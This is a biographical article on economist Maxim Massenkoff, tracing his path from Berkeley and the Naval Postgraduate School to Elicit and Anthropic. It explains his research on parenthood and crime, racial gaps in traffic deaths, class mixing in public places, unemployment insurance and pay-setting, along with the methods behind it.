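# Maxim Massenkoff: from academic economics to economic research at Anthropic

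## Education, posts and the move to Anthropic

Maxim Massenkoff is an economist at Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. He studies what people use AI for in their jobs and whether that use is changing who gets hired. Until the mid-2020s he was an academic who wrote about crime, wages and the places where rich and poor Americans encounter each other, not about AI. He usually wrote with a coauthor and often used records that others had collected for another purpose, such as birth certificates or phone locations.

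The fullest public account of Massenkoff's career is a four-sentence speaker biography that INET Oxford, an economics research institute at the University of Oxford, published for a webinar on his study of AI and the labor market. He received his PhD in economics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020. He was then an assistant professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, then an applied scientist at Elicit, a company that makes an AI research tool, and after that an economist at Anthropic. The biography gives a date only for the doctorate. The other dates have to be inferred from his papers from those years, which give only ranges.

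### Berkeley

Economics PhD students in the United States apply for jobs in the autumn of their last year by sending one paper, the job-market paper, to universities and other employers, who judge them largely on it. Massenkoff's was "Family Formation and Crime", a study of arrests around pregnancy and marriage that he wrote with Evan Rose, a fellow Berkeley student who later joined the University of Chicago. In November 2019 the economics blog Marginal Revolution ran a post on the paper, *More Pregnancy, Less Crime*. It introduced both authors as job-market candidates from Berkeley and praised the results as "blindingly clear in the raw data". Massenkoff's INET Oxford biography lists coverage in the New York Times, The Economist "and, importantly, Marginal Revolution".

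Massenkoff and Rose (2020) still called themselves PhD candidates in a footnote to the July 5, 2020 draft of *Family Formation and Crime*. If the footnote was current, Massenkoff finished his PhD in the second half of that year.

The same footnote lists eighteen people thanked for their comments. Several were Berkeley economists who work on labor markets and public policy, among them David Card, Patrick Kline and Hilary Hoynes. The list doesn't show who his advisers were, since economists thank anyone who read a draft or asked a good question. It also includes Nathan Wilmers, a scholar of work and organizations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who later wrote with Massenkoff about wages and social class. By 2026 the two were publishing together at Anthropic.

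Public sources leave his undergraduate education and his dissertation committee undocumented.

### The Naval Postgraduate School

The US Navy runs the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a graduate university mainly for serving military officers. According to NPS (2024), every student writes a thesis or completes a capstone project, often on a practical question that the student's own service or command has submitted. Recent topics in its defense analysis program included strategic sabotage at sea and using small, slow aircraft to evade air defenses.

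An economist fits into such a place more easily than those titles suggest, because a military is a very large employer that has to recruit, train and pay people. Marigee Bacolod's NPS faculty profile describes a labor economist in the Department of Defense Management who studies skills, how the labor market rewards them, and the economics of education, with applications to the military.

Massenkoff's own publications from these years are almost entirely civilian. His entry in Causal Claims, an index of economics papers, lists three from 2022: the crime paper with Rose, one on traffic deaths with Aaron Chalfin, and one on unemployment insurance with Daphne Skandalis and Ioana Marinescu. An NPS website also carries the abstract of Massenkoff and Wilmers (2023), *Wage Stagnation and the Decline of Standardized Pay Rates, 1974–1991*. The public record does not show his department, which courses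 he taught or which theses he supervised.

Massenkoff was at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey by September 2022, when *Family Formation and Crime*, a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, listed it as his affiliation. Moving straight from a doctorate to a first faculty post is the normal path, but no dated document places him there in the two years before the brief.

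Massenkoff and Wilmers (2022) deposited the data and code for their wage study in December 2022, with NPS listed as Massenkoff's affiliation. MIT's Sloan business school called him an assistant professor at NPS in a 2023 article about the same study, and gave him the same title in *Identifying the U.S. Locations that Most Facilitate Cross-Class Mingling*, an article about his work on social class. The last dated record of him at NPS is the journal version of the crime paper (Massenkoff and Rose, 2024), published in October 2024, which lists his NPS affiliation and email address. Printed affiliations can be out of date, because months can pass between an author's final corrections and the issue date. So he was very probably still at the school when he finished revising the article, but he may have left by the time it came out.

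### Elicit and Anthropic

Elicit makes software that uses language models to help people work through scientific literature. A researcher types in a question, and the tool finds relevant papers, then extracts and organizes their key information. According to Welcome to the Jungle's employer profile, *Elicit*, the company is in Oakland, California, has between 21 and 100 employees, and developed its product from work at a non-profit called Ought. Staff biographies published by Elicit indicate that its customers include pharmaceutical and life-science companies. In a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, Elicit says it wants to supervise how its system reasons rather than the outcome. This means splitting a task such as a literature review into steps that a person can understand.

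Technology companies generally use the title "applied scientist" for researchers whose work is meant to end up in a product. There is no public record of what Massenkoff researched or built at Elicit, or of the months he started and left.

Massenkoff probably joined Anthropic in the last months of 2025. His name does not appear in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 15, 2025, which has six authors and thanks some fifty other people (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). He was one of three joint lead authors of the next edition, published on January 15, 2026, with Ruth Appel and Peter McCrory (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026). That edition used data from November 2025, so the work on it must have run through the end of the year. He may have joined before the September report, since a new employee can easily be missing from acknowledgements. If he did join in late 2025,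 his time at Elicit was short, at most fifteen months if he was still at NPS in October 2024.

No public statement by Massenkoff on why he left academia, or why he left Elicit, has come to light.

He works on Anthropic's economics team, which studies the impact of AI on individuals, firms and whole economies and funds outside research, according to Anthropic's *Economics*. In February 2026, Anthropic advertised for a researcher on the team to measure AI's effects on the global economy and develop new methods for the Economic Index (*Research Economist, Economic Research*, 2026). The advertisement describes a general post on the team, not his own.

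His publications are better evidence of what he does, and they include more than the Index. He is a coauthor of *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 study of the company's own workforce. He also wrote *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) with Wilmers and McCrory, an interview study of companies that use Claude, published on November 23.

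The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on how people and businesses use Claude. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 with a sample of about a million conversations from a single week. The company told Axios that it filtered the sample down to conversations about work (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). The researchers match conversations to entries in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They also separate automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, where the user works through it with the model.

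### The methods he brought with him

Massenkoff trained in applied microeconomics, the branch of economics that uses data on people, firms or places to answer specific empirical questions, such as whether having a child makes someone less likely to commit a crime, or whether a change in how factories set pay lowered wages. These questions are nearly always hard to answer because the groups being compared also differ in other ways. People who have children, for example, differ from people who don't in ways that also affect whether the police arrest them, so a plain comparison mixes the effect of the child with the effects of those other differences. Researchers can't assign pregnancies at random, as they would a treatment in a laboratory experiment, so economists look for comparisons in existing data that come close to an experiment.

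One of their tools is the event study, in which the researcher lines people up by the date of an event in their lives and tracks an outcome before and after it. In the crime paper, month 0 is the thirty-day period that starts on the day of birth, month −9 is roughly when the pregnancy begins, and the window runs for three years on either side. A mother who gave birth in 1998 and one who gave birth in 2007 both contribute to month 0. The researcher then plots the average outcome for each month. If the event matters, the line should bend at the event and not a year earlier.

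A chart like that can still mislead, because people age as they move across it. Offending changes with age whether or not anyone has a baby. To strip this out, the 2020 draft fits a regression:

arrestᵢₜ = αᵢ + Σₖ δₖ · 1(t = k) + Xᵢₜ′β + εᵢₜ

The left side equals 1 if person *i* was arrested in month *t*, counted from the birth, and 0 otherwise. αᵢ is a separate baseline for each person, which accounts for anything about them that stays fixed, such as where they grew up. Xᵢₜ controls for age with a flexible curve and markers for having passed 18 and 21. The last term, ε, is whatever remains unexplained. The quantities of interest are the δₖ, which measure how far the chance of arrest in each month *k* of the window departs from what the person's baseline and age would predict.

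A woman's age and the months since the birth increase together, so data on her alone cannot separate their effects. The regression separates them by comparing women of the same age who have children at different times, such as a 24-year-old who has just become pregnant and another whose first pregnancy is still years away. Massenkoff and Rose also pool all months before the three-year window into one group and all months after it into another, so that the age terms, personal baselines and event months do not duplicate one another.

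All of this assumes that nothing else that affects arrests happens at the same moment as the event. A new relationship is the obvious worry, since it might calm someone down and also lead to a pregnancy. The data allow a partial check. If the relationship were causing the drop, arrests should start falling before month −9, because some couples are together for a while before they conceive. The same goes for the decision to try for a child, since not everyone who tries succeeds at once. Both explanations are therefore hard to square with a flat line before the pregnancy followed by a sudden break, though a coincidence with very exact timing could still produce that pattern.

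The other tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose Northtown starts a job-training program and Southtown does not. Over the next year, the share of adults with a job rises from 60 to 66 percent in Northtown and from 70 to 73 percent in Southtown. The final 7-point gap doesn't show that the training did harm, because Northtown started 10 points behind. Southtown gained 3 points without a program, perhaps because the whole economy was growing, so Northtown's 6-point gain may not all be due to the training. Subtracting Southtown's gain from Northtown's gives an estimated program effect of 6 − 3 = 3 points.

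The two towns can start at different levels, because the subtraction removes the starting gap, but the method works only if they would have changed by the same amount without the training. Economists call this requirement parallel trends. Suppose Northtown was already catching up and would have gained 5 points without the program. The true effect is then 1 point, and the estimate of 3 points is triple that. Nobody can observe what Northtown would have done without the program, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years and, if they did, argue that they would have continued to.

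In the 2024 journal version of the crime paper, Massenkoff and Rose moved from one tool toward the other. They kept the timeline around the birth but compared parents with people of the same ages who would have their own children one to five years later in life. The later parents had lower arrest rates to begin with, much as Southtown had higher employment, but that difference alone does not invalidate the comparison. Massenkoff and Rose had to show that arrests rose and fell with age in a similar way in both groups, and they report that the two profiles track each other closely.

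Five years passed between the job-market season and that journal issue, which is not unusual in economics. In the meantime the study circulated as a working paper, a paper released before, or without, publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Massenkoff and Rose (2022) issued a version through the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet for such papers, with a standard notice that the series is for discussion and comment and has not been peer-reviewed. Anthropic publishes much faster. It released the September 2025 Index report about a month after collecting the newest data in it, and the January 2026 report about two months after.

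## Research on crime and public safety

### Parenthood as a turning point

Economists who study crime mostly ask how policing and punishment deter it, while sociologists have paid more attention to events that tie a person to other people. In 1990 Robert Sampson and John Laub argued that such an event can be a "turning point", after which an offender stops because crime would put his new bonds at risk. In old records on 500 delinquents in Boston, they found that those who were attached to a spouse or had a stable job were more likely to give up crime. Later work applied the idea to parenthood. Parents with criminal records often told interviewers that without their children they would be in prison or on drugs.

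Interviews like these can't show which change came first, since people already leaving crime behind may be more ready to start a family. Surveys hadn't settled the question either. In *Online Appendix for Family formation and crime*, Massenkoff and Rose (2023) list dozens of earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, teenage fathers reported more offending after the birth, while in another, fathers used fewer drugs but were no less likely to be arrested. Norwegian records on about 208,000 people showed a lasting decline in offending that began before the birth. But according to the journal version of the crime paper, the Norwegian work tracked offending only by year, so it couldn't distinguish a change at conception from one some months earlier.

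To see the timing month by month, Massenkoff and Rose linked Washington State's records of criminal charges from 1992 to 2015 to its birth certificates, and then to its marriage and divorce indexes. They paired people who had the same date of birth and nearly identical names, and dropped anyone who matched several people in the criminal records. Washington suited this work because its hospitals were among the first to let unmarried fathers acknowledge paternity at the birth, so 85 percent of births to unmarried mothers could be traced to a named father. The main samples include 532,790 first-time mothers and 502,900 first-time fathers. About 19 percent of the mothers and 34 percent of the fathers had at least one charge during the period.

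The main outcome is whether a person had a charge in a given month for a property crime, drugs, drunk driving or vandalism. In the published paper the event study is only a check, and the headline estimates come from the difference-in-differences comparison with people who became parents later:

effectₖ = (Pₖ − P₋₉) − (Lₖ − L₋₉)

P is the parents' arrest rate in month *k*, and L is the later parents' rate at the same ages. The baseline is month −9, around conception. Women who gave birth at 21 are compared with women who gave birth between 22 and 26. Later parents leave the comparison nine months before their own child is born, because pregnancy may change their behavior too.

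Mothers' arrests fall by nearly 100 percent during pregnancy, then rebound and settle about 50 percent below their level at conception. Fathers' arrests fall by about 30 percent during the pregnancy and stay roughly 20 percent lower for the next three years. Most of the fathers' drop comes six to seven months before the birth, when many men first learn that their partner is pregnant. The change is small in absolute terms, with the share of first-time fathers arrested for a drug offense falling from 1.7 percent in the year before the pregnancy to 1.2 percent in the year after the birth.

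That is still a large effect by the standards of crime policy. Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the 2019 Marginal Revolution post, had studied "three strikes" sentencing and found that the prospect of at least twenty more years in prison cut reoffending by only about 17 percent. He called the effect of pregnancy "astoundingly large".

Massenkoff and Rose favor the explanation that a baby lastingly changes parents' preferences, rather than just keeping them busy. The long-run decline in arrests comes almost entirely from unmarried parents. Survey research finds that only 18 percent of such couples still live together five years after the birth, so many of these fathers do little daily childcare. A second child also takes up time but brings only a brief dip in arrests. Their argument relies on ruling out other explanations, because the records don't measure preferences directly.

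Monthly arrests of fathers for domestic violence, however, rose from below 10 per 10,000 men just before the pregnancy to about 15 just after the birth, and 8 percent of unmarried first-time fathers had such an arrest within two years. This increase offset about half of the fall in fathers' other arrests.

Arrests of both men and women fall by about half over the years before the wedding and then level off, so marriage doesn't look like the classic turning point in these data. Massenkoff and Rose interpret this as couples marrying once they have settled down, though they allow that the relationship itself may have helped them do so. Their marriage sample includes only couples who had a child together at some point, because Washington's marriage certificates don't list birth dates and could be linked to arrests only through a child's birth certificate.

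### Is the pregnancy really the cause?

Some other change in a person's life could explain both the pregnancy and the drop in arrests. For example, finding steady work might lead a man to stop selling drugs and start a family. The suddenness of the drop at conception counts against this explanation, as does the evidence from teenage mothers. Their arrests also fell by half, and their pregnancies are less likely to result from a decision to settle down, since 78 percent of teenage mothers say in surveys that the pregnancy was unintended.

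Massenkoff and Rose also compare parents of live-born children with parents whose child was stillborn after at least 20 weeks of pregnancy. Both groups conceived, so whatever led up to the pregnancy should have affected both. If their arrest rates diverge afterward, the child is the likely reason. The table gives age-adjusted estimates of how the number of unmarried parents per 10,000 arrested in a six-month period changed from before the pregnancy to after the birth.

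| | After a stillbirth | After a live birth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers, four main crime types | +10 | −88 | −98 |
| Mothers, four main crime types | −102 | −174 | −72 |
| Fathers, domestic violence | +79 | +111 | +32 |

Fathers' arrests for the main crime types fell only when the child lived, and the difference is about 17 percent of the average rate. The mothers' results are harder to interpret because their arrests also fell after a stillbirth, by more than half as much as after a live birth. Pregnancy itself, or something else that happened around the same time, may have changed their behavior. Fathers' domestic violence arrests also rose after a stillbirth, by most of the increase seen after a live birth. One reason may be that couples are more likely to be together around a pregnancy than two or three years before it. Massenkoff and Rose note that these arrests rise before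 conception, as relationships form.

The comparison has weaknesses, which the paper acknowledges. It rests on fewer than 1,400 unmarried fathers and 1,300 unmarried mothers who had a stillbirth. Grief could raise arrests among these parents, which would exaggerate the benefit of having a living child, though the estimates are similar when limited to the period starting six months after the birth. Drug use and violence can also contribute to a stillbirth, so the two groups may have differed before the birth.

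Birth records leave out pregnancies that end in abortion, about a fifth of the total in those years. Massenkoff and Rose reply that their estimates describe couples who have the child. They also calculate that if half of all potential parents were missing from the data, including them would still leave a long-run decline of over 10 percent for men and 35 percent for women. Drug arrests fell by a similar 20 percent among 69,900 fathers known to be in Washington four to five years after the birth because they were charged there with a traffic or drunk-driving offense. This suggests that the decline did not appear simply because parents moved away and the state stopped recording their arrests.

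The data count charges rather than crimes, and this limitation is the hardest to get around. Offenses that nobody reports or detects are missing, so a fall in drug arrests could mean that people used fewer drugs or that they used them in private instead of in public. Raw counts can also mislead. Mothers' arrests for drunk driving eventually returned to their old level, probably because mothers were driving more rather than because they had gone back to drinking. Their arrests for driving without a license rose steadily over the same years. Among mothers aged 20 or younger, alcohol offenses, most commonly possession, fell sharply and mostly stayed down.

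Police may also be more lenient with a visibly pregnant woman. Massenkoff and Rose date each case by the alleged offense instead of the arrest, which accounts for delayed arrests but not for arrests that are never made. This concern does not apply to the decline among fathers. The increase in domestic violence arrests could reflect women becoming more willing to call the police once there is a baby in the home. In response, Massenkoff and Rose cite a national survey in which 1.7 percent of mothers reported physical violence during pregnancy and 3.1 percent in the year after it. They also find a much larger spike among men who later divorced, as one would expect if the arrests reflect real violence. They concede that this evidence is indirect.

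### A new gap in traffic deaths

Massenkoff wrote his other work on public safety with Aaron Chalfin, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Penn Today, the university's news site, identified Massenkoff at the time as an assistant professor of manpower and economics in the Naval Postgraduate School's Department of Defense Management.

For decades Black and white Americans died in traffic at similar rates, although most causes of death show a racial gap. *A New Racial Disparity in Traffic Fatalities* (Chalfin and Massenkoff, 2022) examines why that changed. In 2015 the Black death rate passed the white rate for the first time in nearly forty years. It was 14 percent higher in 2019 and 34 percent higher in 2020, and Chalfin and Massenkoff estimate the excess at about 4,000 deaths between 2014 and 2020. They used the federal census of fatal crashes, in which some states record race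 carelessly, and checked it against death certificates, which show the same divergence. The gap opened in nearly every state, in both cities and rural areas.

No single natural experiment could explain a national trend like this, so Chalfin and Massenkoff work by elimination. They set aside possible causes that did not change differently for Black and white Americans around 2014. Worse emergency care, for example, should not affect people who die at the scene of the crash, but the racial gap in deaths is just as visible among them.

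One of the two remaining explanations is that Black Americans spent more time on the road. In a national time-use survey, their average time in a vehicle rose from 57.7 to 60.8 minutes a day after 2014, while white Americans' fell from 67.4 to 66.0. That is a 7.7 percent increase relative to white Americans. If each extra minute is as dangerous as the average one, the increase accounts for about half of the 14 percent gap, though the survey is noisy enough that the true share could be from 24 to 87 percent. The calculation also stops in 2019, so it can't explain the jump in 2020.

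The other possible explanation is drug use. Overdose deaths roughly quadrupled among Black Americans after 2014 and more than doubled among white Americans, and toxicology tests on drivers killed in crashes also show a widening racial gap. A statistical decomposition attributes 21 to 26 percent of the traffic gap to drugs. The evidence is mixed, though, because the crash database's broader measure of drug involvement follows similar trends for both groups.

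A popular rival explanation is the "Ferguson effect", the idea that police pulled back from enforcement after the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri. Chalfin and Massenkoff answer that traffic stops fell for everyone, and that changes in speeding and seat belt use did not differ by race. Their figures leave some room for doubt, because the share of young Black men who reported a stop in the past year fell from 17 to 10 percent between 2011 and 2018, a noticeably larger drop than the one from 19 to 14 percent among young white men. They call the gap "in part, mysterious" and do not rule out policing as a cause.

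How new the disparity is depends on how it is measured. Before 2014, Black and white Americans died at about the same rate per person, but Black Americans spent less time in vehicles, so their risk per hour was probably already higher. Boston University's *Racial Disparities in Traffic Fatalities Wider Than Previously Known* describes a separate analysis that found higher death rates per mile traveled for Black Americans. This doesn't contradict the change after 2014, but it means that equal rates per person had hidden an older inequality.

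### Crime per hour in public

*Activity-adjusted crime rates show that public safety worsened in 2020* (Massenkoff and Chalfin, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examines what crime counts should be divided by to measure public safety. In 2020, homicides in the United States rose by nearly 30 percent while most other violent crime fell, so people could cite figures to argue that the country had become either safer or more dangerous. An ordinary crime rate divides crimes by residents. Massenkoff told Penn Today that this is meant to capture risk but stops doing so when people stay indoors.

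In a hypothetical city, residents spend 100 million hours in public in one year and there are 1,000 street robberies, or 10 per million hours. The next year, robberies fall by 20 percent, to 800, and time in public falls by 35 percent, to 65 million hours. The robbery rate per resident falls by 20 percent, but the rate per million hours in public rises to 12.3, so each hour in public is about 23 percent riskier.

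To estimate the risk of violent crime per hour spent outside, Massenkoff and Chalfin counted violent crimes in public places in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They estimated time outside from phone locations and from the time-use survey. From March to December 2020, public violence was 19 percent lower than a year earlier, but the risk per hour was 15 to 30 percent higher, depending on the measure of activity. The gap was widest in April, when street crime fell by more than 30 percent and the risk rose by about 40 percent. The absolute risk remained small. In City Journal, Chalfin put it at just over 9 crimes per million hours in 2019 and about 11.5 in 2020.

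Criminologists had proposed activity-based crime rates long before Massenkoff and Chalfin. In *The Promise and Challenge of Activity-Based Crime Rates*, Vaughan, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trace alternatives to population-based rates back to 1965 and warn that data on crimes and hours often come from sources that don't match well. Massenkoff and Chalfin have that problem too, since they compare police records from three cities with phone data and a national survey. It helps that every measure they tried showed a large and prolonged drop in time outside, according to How to Justice's *Crime Went Down During the Pandemic. But Cities Got More Dangerous*.

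Chalfin also addressed three objections in City Journal. Victims might have changed how often they reported crimes, but the national victimization survey shows little sign of this. The people still going out might always have been at higher risk, but if anything, older people, who are at lower risk, made up a larger share of them. Activity might have shifted toward dangerous neighborhoods, but the risk also rose within neighborhoods.

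Comparing risk within neighborhoods does not by itself account for the time of day. *Urban Crime*, a separate study of Chicago, found that crime per person present varies as much across the hours and days of the week within a neighborhood as it does between neighborhoods. If people stopped commuting and going out for lunch but still went out at night, the average hour outside could have become riskier even if no particular hour did.

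Chalfin and Massenkoff make no claim about why the risk rose, but Chalfin mentioned several possibilities to Penn Today, including frustration over COVID, changes in policing and "fewer eyes on the street". The last would mean that empty streets themselves added to the risk.

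## Research on social class, wages and unemployment

Massenkoff used phone locations again in *Rubbing Shoulders* (2023), a study with Nathan Wilmers of how often rich and poor Americans are in the same place. Census data show that the two groups largely live apart, but they don't record who visits the shops, restaurants and parks where people spend much of their day. The study gave the first national estimates of class segregation in such places.

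### Measuring isolation

The data covered December 2021 to July 2022 and came from SafeGraph, a company that pools location records from mobile phones. SafeGraph treats the place where a phone spends most nights as its owner's home. To protect privacy, it releases only monthly counts of how many people from each census neighborhood visited each shop, church or park. These neighborhoods have about 1,500 residents on average. Massenkoff and Wilmers sorted them into fifths by median household income, so "the rich" in this study are the residents of the richest fifth of neighborhoods, whatever their own income.

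The main measure is exposure, the chance that someone a visitor encounters belongs to a given income group. In simplified notation, the exposure of group *f* to group *g* is:

exposure(g, f) = Σₖ vₖ(f) · sₖ(g) ÷ Σₖ vₖ(f)

Here vₖ(f) is the number of visits group *f* makes to place *k*, and sₖ(g) is the share of the other visitors there who come from group *g*. This share leaves out people from the visitor's own neighborhood. A group's isolation is its exposure to itself.

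Suppose the residents of a rich neighborhood make 60 visits a month to a café and 40 to a diner. Of the other visitors, 50 percent are rich at the café and 20 percent at the diner. The residents' isolation is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 percent. If all income groups mixed at random, it would be about 20 percent.

In the real data, isolation is 41 percent for the richest fifth, 31 percent for the poorest, and 24 to 26 percent for the groups in between. Only 9 percent of the people the rich encounter come from the poorest neighborhoods. The isolation of the rich almost disappears in rural counties, where the poor are more isolated than anywhere else. The poorest neighborhoods with a non-white majority are more isolated than those with a white majority.

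Neighborhood income is a rough measure of a person's own income. If a golf course attracts the wealthiest residents of a poor neighborhood, for example, the data will wrongly show poor people mixing with the rich. Massenkoff and Wilmers argue that such errors understate isolation, and they find the same pattern in neighborhoods where most households have similar incomes. The monthly counts are a bigger problem, because a nurse who buys coffee at six and a lawyer who comes in at ten are counted as encountering each other. A time-use survey shows that rich and poor people eat out at similar hours, which eases this concern for restaurants but not for shops or gyms.

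### What keeps the groups apart

To find out what drives isolation, Massenkoff and Wilmers recalculated it as if every income group divided its visits the same way. Suppose the rich make 80 percent of their visits near home, where 45 percent of the other visitors are rich, and 20 percent farther away, where 30 percent are. Their isolation is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 = 42 percent. If they split their visits evenly between near and far, their isolation would be 37.5 percent, so staying close to home accounts for 4.5 points.

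Differences in the kinds of business that rich and poor people visit explain almost none of the separation between them. Golf courses and country clubs make up about 2.5 times as large a share of rich people's visits as of poor people's, but assuming that every group splits its visits among 453 industries in the same way barely changes the results. Rich and poor people still go to different businesses within the same industry, such as different drugstores.

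Distance matters more. About 80 percent of visits are within ten miles of home, where isolation is highest. If people were equally likely to travel any distance up to 50 miles, the isolation of the rich would fall from 41 to 35 percent, removing 28 percent of the excess over random mixing. For the poor, the same change would remove about 18 percent. In their abstract, Massenkoff and Wilmers round the contribution of distance to "about one-third".

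Brand has a moderate effect. If all groups visited each chain equally often, the isolation of the rich at chains would fall by 4 points, a fifth of the excess, and that of the poor by 2 points. Much of the separation is between branches of the same chain. For example, the McDonald's in Danville, a wealthy suburb of Oakland, has mostly rich customers. Equalizing both brand and distance lowers the isolation of the rich at chains almost to 20 percent, but has less effect on the isolation of the poor. According to the abstract, the two factors explain only about half of the isolation of the rich. The share is probably this low because 38 percent of visits are to independent places, where the adjustment matters less.

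These exercises hold the mix of people at each place fixed, so they don't predict what would happen if people changed their habits. If many rich people started driving to distant restaurants, for example, the mix there would change.

### Places that mix and places that isolate

The table shows what percentage of the people encountered at each place belong to the visitor's own income group.

| Place | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
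|---|---|---|
| All places | 31 | 41 |
| Olive Garden | 22 | 30 |
| Starbucks | 24 | 45 |
| Dollar General | 42 | 19 |
| Post offices | 41 | 41 |
| Churches | 40 | 44 |
| Libraries | 38 | 50 |

Olive Garden, a casual Italian-themed restaurant chain, is less isolating than the average place for both rich and poor customers. Starbucks brings poor customers into contact with richer ones, but rich customers there mostly encounter each other. At Dollar General, a discount store, rich customers encounter poorer ones, while poor customers mostly encounter each other.

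Because a diverse place contributes little to mixing if few people go there, Massenkoff and Wilmers removed one industry or chain at a time from the data and recalculated how much the classes mixed. Restaurants with table service contribute the most of any industry, almost entirely by exposing poor people to richer ones. Among chains, McDonald's and Wendy's have the highest average scores, but they leave the poor slightly more isolated. Olive Garden, Applebee's, Chili's and IHOP increase mixing for both groups. Pharmacies such as CVS and Walgreens reduce mixing because rich customers use the branches in their own neighborhoods.

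All these effects are small. Table-service restaurants as a whole raise mixing by about 0.35 percent. In *How Olive Garden and IHOP build relationships across income classes*, Somers joked that communities should invest "in pancakes, not public parks", but the study did not test what happens when a restaurant opens.

San Francisco and New York restrict chain stores, but Massenkoff and Wilmers point out that large chains attract a higher share of poor visitors than independent businesses in the same city. Libraries also attract poorer visitors than the average place in their city, so public spending on them tends to reach people with lower incomes. Rich and poor people don't necessarily use the same branch, though. In the final version of the study, *Rubbing shoulders* (2025), published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Massenkoff and Wilmers list libraries alongside dollar stores as places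 that isolate their visitors.

The restaurant finding received wide press coverage. In Marketplace's *Want to make friends from a different economic class?* (2023), Massenkoff said that rich and poor people were most likely to mix at chains like Olive Garden, though he and Wilmers had expected churches or libraries. He also discussed the study on NPR's economics podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, and Catherine Rampell wrote about it in The Washington Post, according to MIT News.

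### Encounters and friendships

Cunningham (2023), in *Shops and restaurants can help blur class lines*, objected that people who appear together in such data may have shared a restaurant or other commercial space for an hour or less without speaking. He compared the data to hypothetical phone records from the Titanic, which would have shown all classes close together on one ship, even though only a quarter of third-class passengers survived, compared with 62 percent in first class.

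In Market Urbanism's *Rubbing Shoulders*, Dylan DelliSanti contrasts chain restaurants with a New York delicatessen described by the writer Jane Jacobs, where neighbors left their house keys for visiting friends. He doubts that anyone gets to know people that well at a Cheesecake Factory. He also suggests that chains stand out as places where rich and poor meet partly because American zoning and car-dependent cities leave few others.

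Massenkoff and Wilmers offer two pieces of evidence that the encounters they measure matter. First, the rich and poor are just as isolated when the data include only places where people are more likely to talk, such as cafés, churches, gyms and bars. That list also includes fast-food restaurants, which weakens the test. Second, they compare their results with a measure of friendships between people of lower and higher socioeconomic status, which the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues built from Facebook data for each ZIP code.

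The two measures are closely related. Where poor residents' exposure to the rich is 20 points higher, the share of lower-status residents' friends who have higher status is about 11 points higher. Controlling for residents' age, race, education and income shrinks the association by a little over a third. The association also holds in a stricter test, in which Massenkoff and Wilmers replace actual encounters in a ZIP code with encounters predicted from which chains operate there and who visits those chains in other areas.

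So their measure tracks a real aspect of social life, but the comparison can't show that the restaurants led to the friendships. Friends may have met at school and gone to Applebee's together later, and chains may choose to open in areas that are already mixed. The comparison also doesn't resolve Cunningham's objection about how meaningful any single encounter is.

### Unemployment insurance and race

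Massenkoff's labor market research from these years looks at rules set by governments and employers. Each US state decides who qualifies for unemployment insurance and how much they receive. In *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System* (2022), economists Daphné Skandalis (University of Copenhagen), Ioana Marinescu (University of Pennsylvania) and Massenkoff measured how much the differences between states disadvantage Black workers.

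Good data on this question are scarce because surveys miss a large share of benefits and the federal government does not combine the states' own records. The three economists instead used audits that the Department of Labor has required since 2002, in which every state reviews a random sample of both paid and denied claims. The audits record each claimant's race, past earnings and reason for leaving the last job. Together they provide a national sample of claimants, and the economists used the data through 2017.

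In that sample, 76 percent of white claimants and 61 percent of Black claimants were eligible for benefits. When ineligible claimants are counted as receiving nothing, benefits replaced 36 percent of white claimants' earlier earnings and 29 percent of Black claimants'. The replacement rate for Black claimants was 18.3 percent lower, based on unrounded figures.

To explain the gap, Skandalis and colleagues used data on white claimants only to estimate how each state converts a work history into a benefit. They then used these estimates to separate the effect of claimants' work histories from the effect of state rules. Differences in work history, such as lower earnings before the job loss, create a 10.2 percent gap, and differences in state rules create an 8.4 percent gap. Together these account for the whole difference, so the researchers found no sign that officials applied the same rules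 differently to Black and white claimants. The work-history gap may still reflect discrimination, since employers' treatment of Black workers affects what they earn and how long they keep their jobs.

This breakdown depends on claimants' work histories, some of which are incomplete, so the researchers had to approximate the missing information. They therefore repeated the analysis using only the rules on earnings and weeks worked, for which the data are complete. Differences in those rules alone create a 4.8 percent gap.

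Skandalis and colleagues estimate that raising benefits does more good and costs less in states where more of the claimants are Black, which suggests that local conditions do not justify the strict rules there. Such rules might have made sense if, for example, higher benefits in those states kept people out of work for much longer. The result relies on a standard economic model of how people value insurance and respond to it, though it holds under several sets of assumptions. In a plain-language summary, *New research shows that differences in state Unemployment Insurance rules cause inequity*, Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff suggest higher federal minimum standards.

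### The decline of standardized pay

In their earlier study of wage stagnation, Massenkoff and Wilmers examined the rules employers use to set pay. Standardized pay rates depend on a worker's job title and seniority, while discretionary pay also lets managers reward individual workers, for example with merit raises.

The data came from a survey held in the National Archives that had asked employers in 130 local labor markets since 1974 what they paid for common blue-collar jobs and how they set that pay. According to the American Economic Association's *Falling wages and discretionary pay-setting practices* (2023), the share of these jobs with standardized rates fell from about three quarters in 1974 to half in 1991. In an event study, real wages dropped by about 1 percent when an employer abandoned standardized rates, and stayed lower. The lowest-paid workers in a job lost the most, as did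 workers at employers that had paid above the market rate.

Real wages for janitors, food service workers and other blue-collar workers outside the skilled trades fell by around 30 percent from their 1978 peak. Massenkoff and Wilmers attribute between 1 and 20 percent of this decline to the change in pay-setting, depending on their assumptions.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because an employer may drop its pay schedule after deciding to hold wages down. Massenkoff and Wilmers see the change as one way that workers' weaker bargaining power lowered their pay. Massenkoff told the American Economic Association that high inflation might also have "scared firms away from getting locked into much higher salaries".

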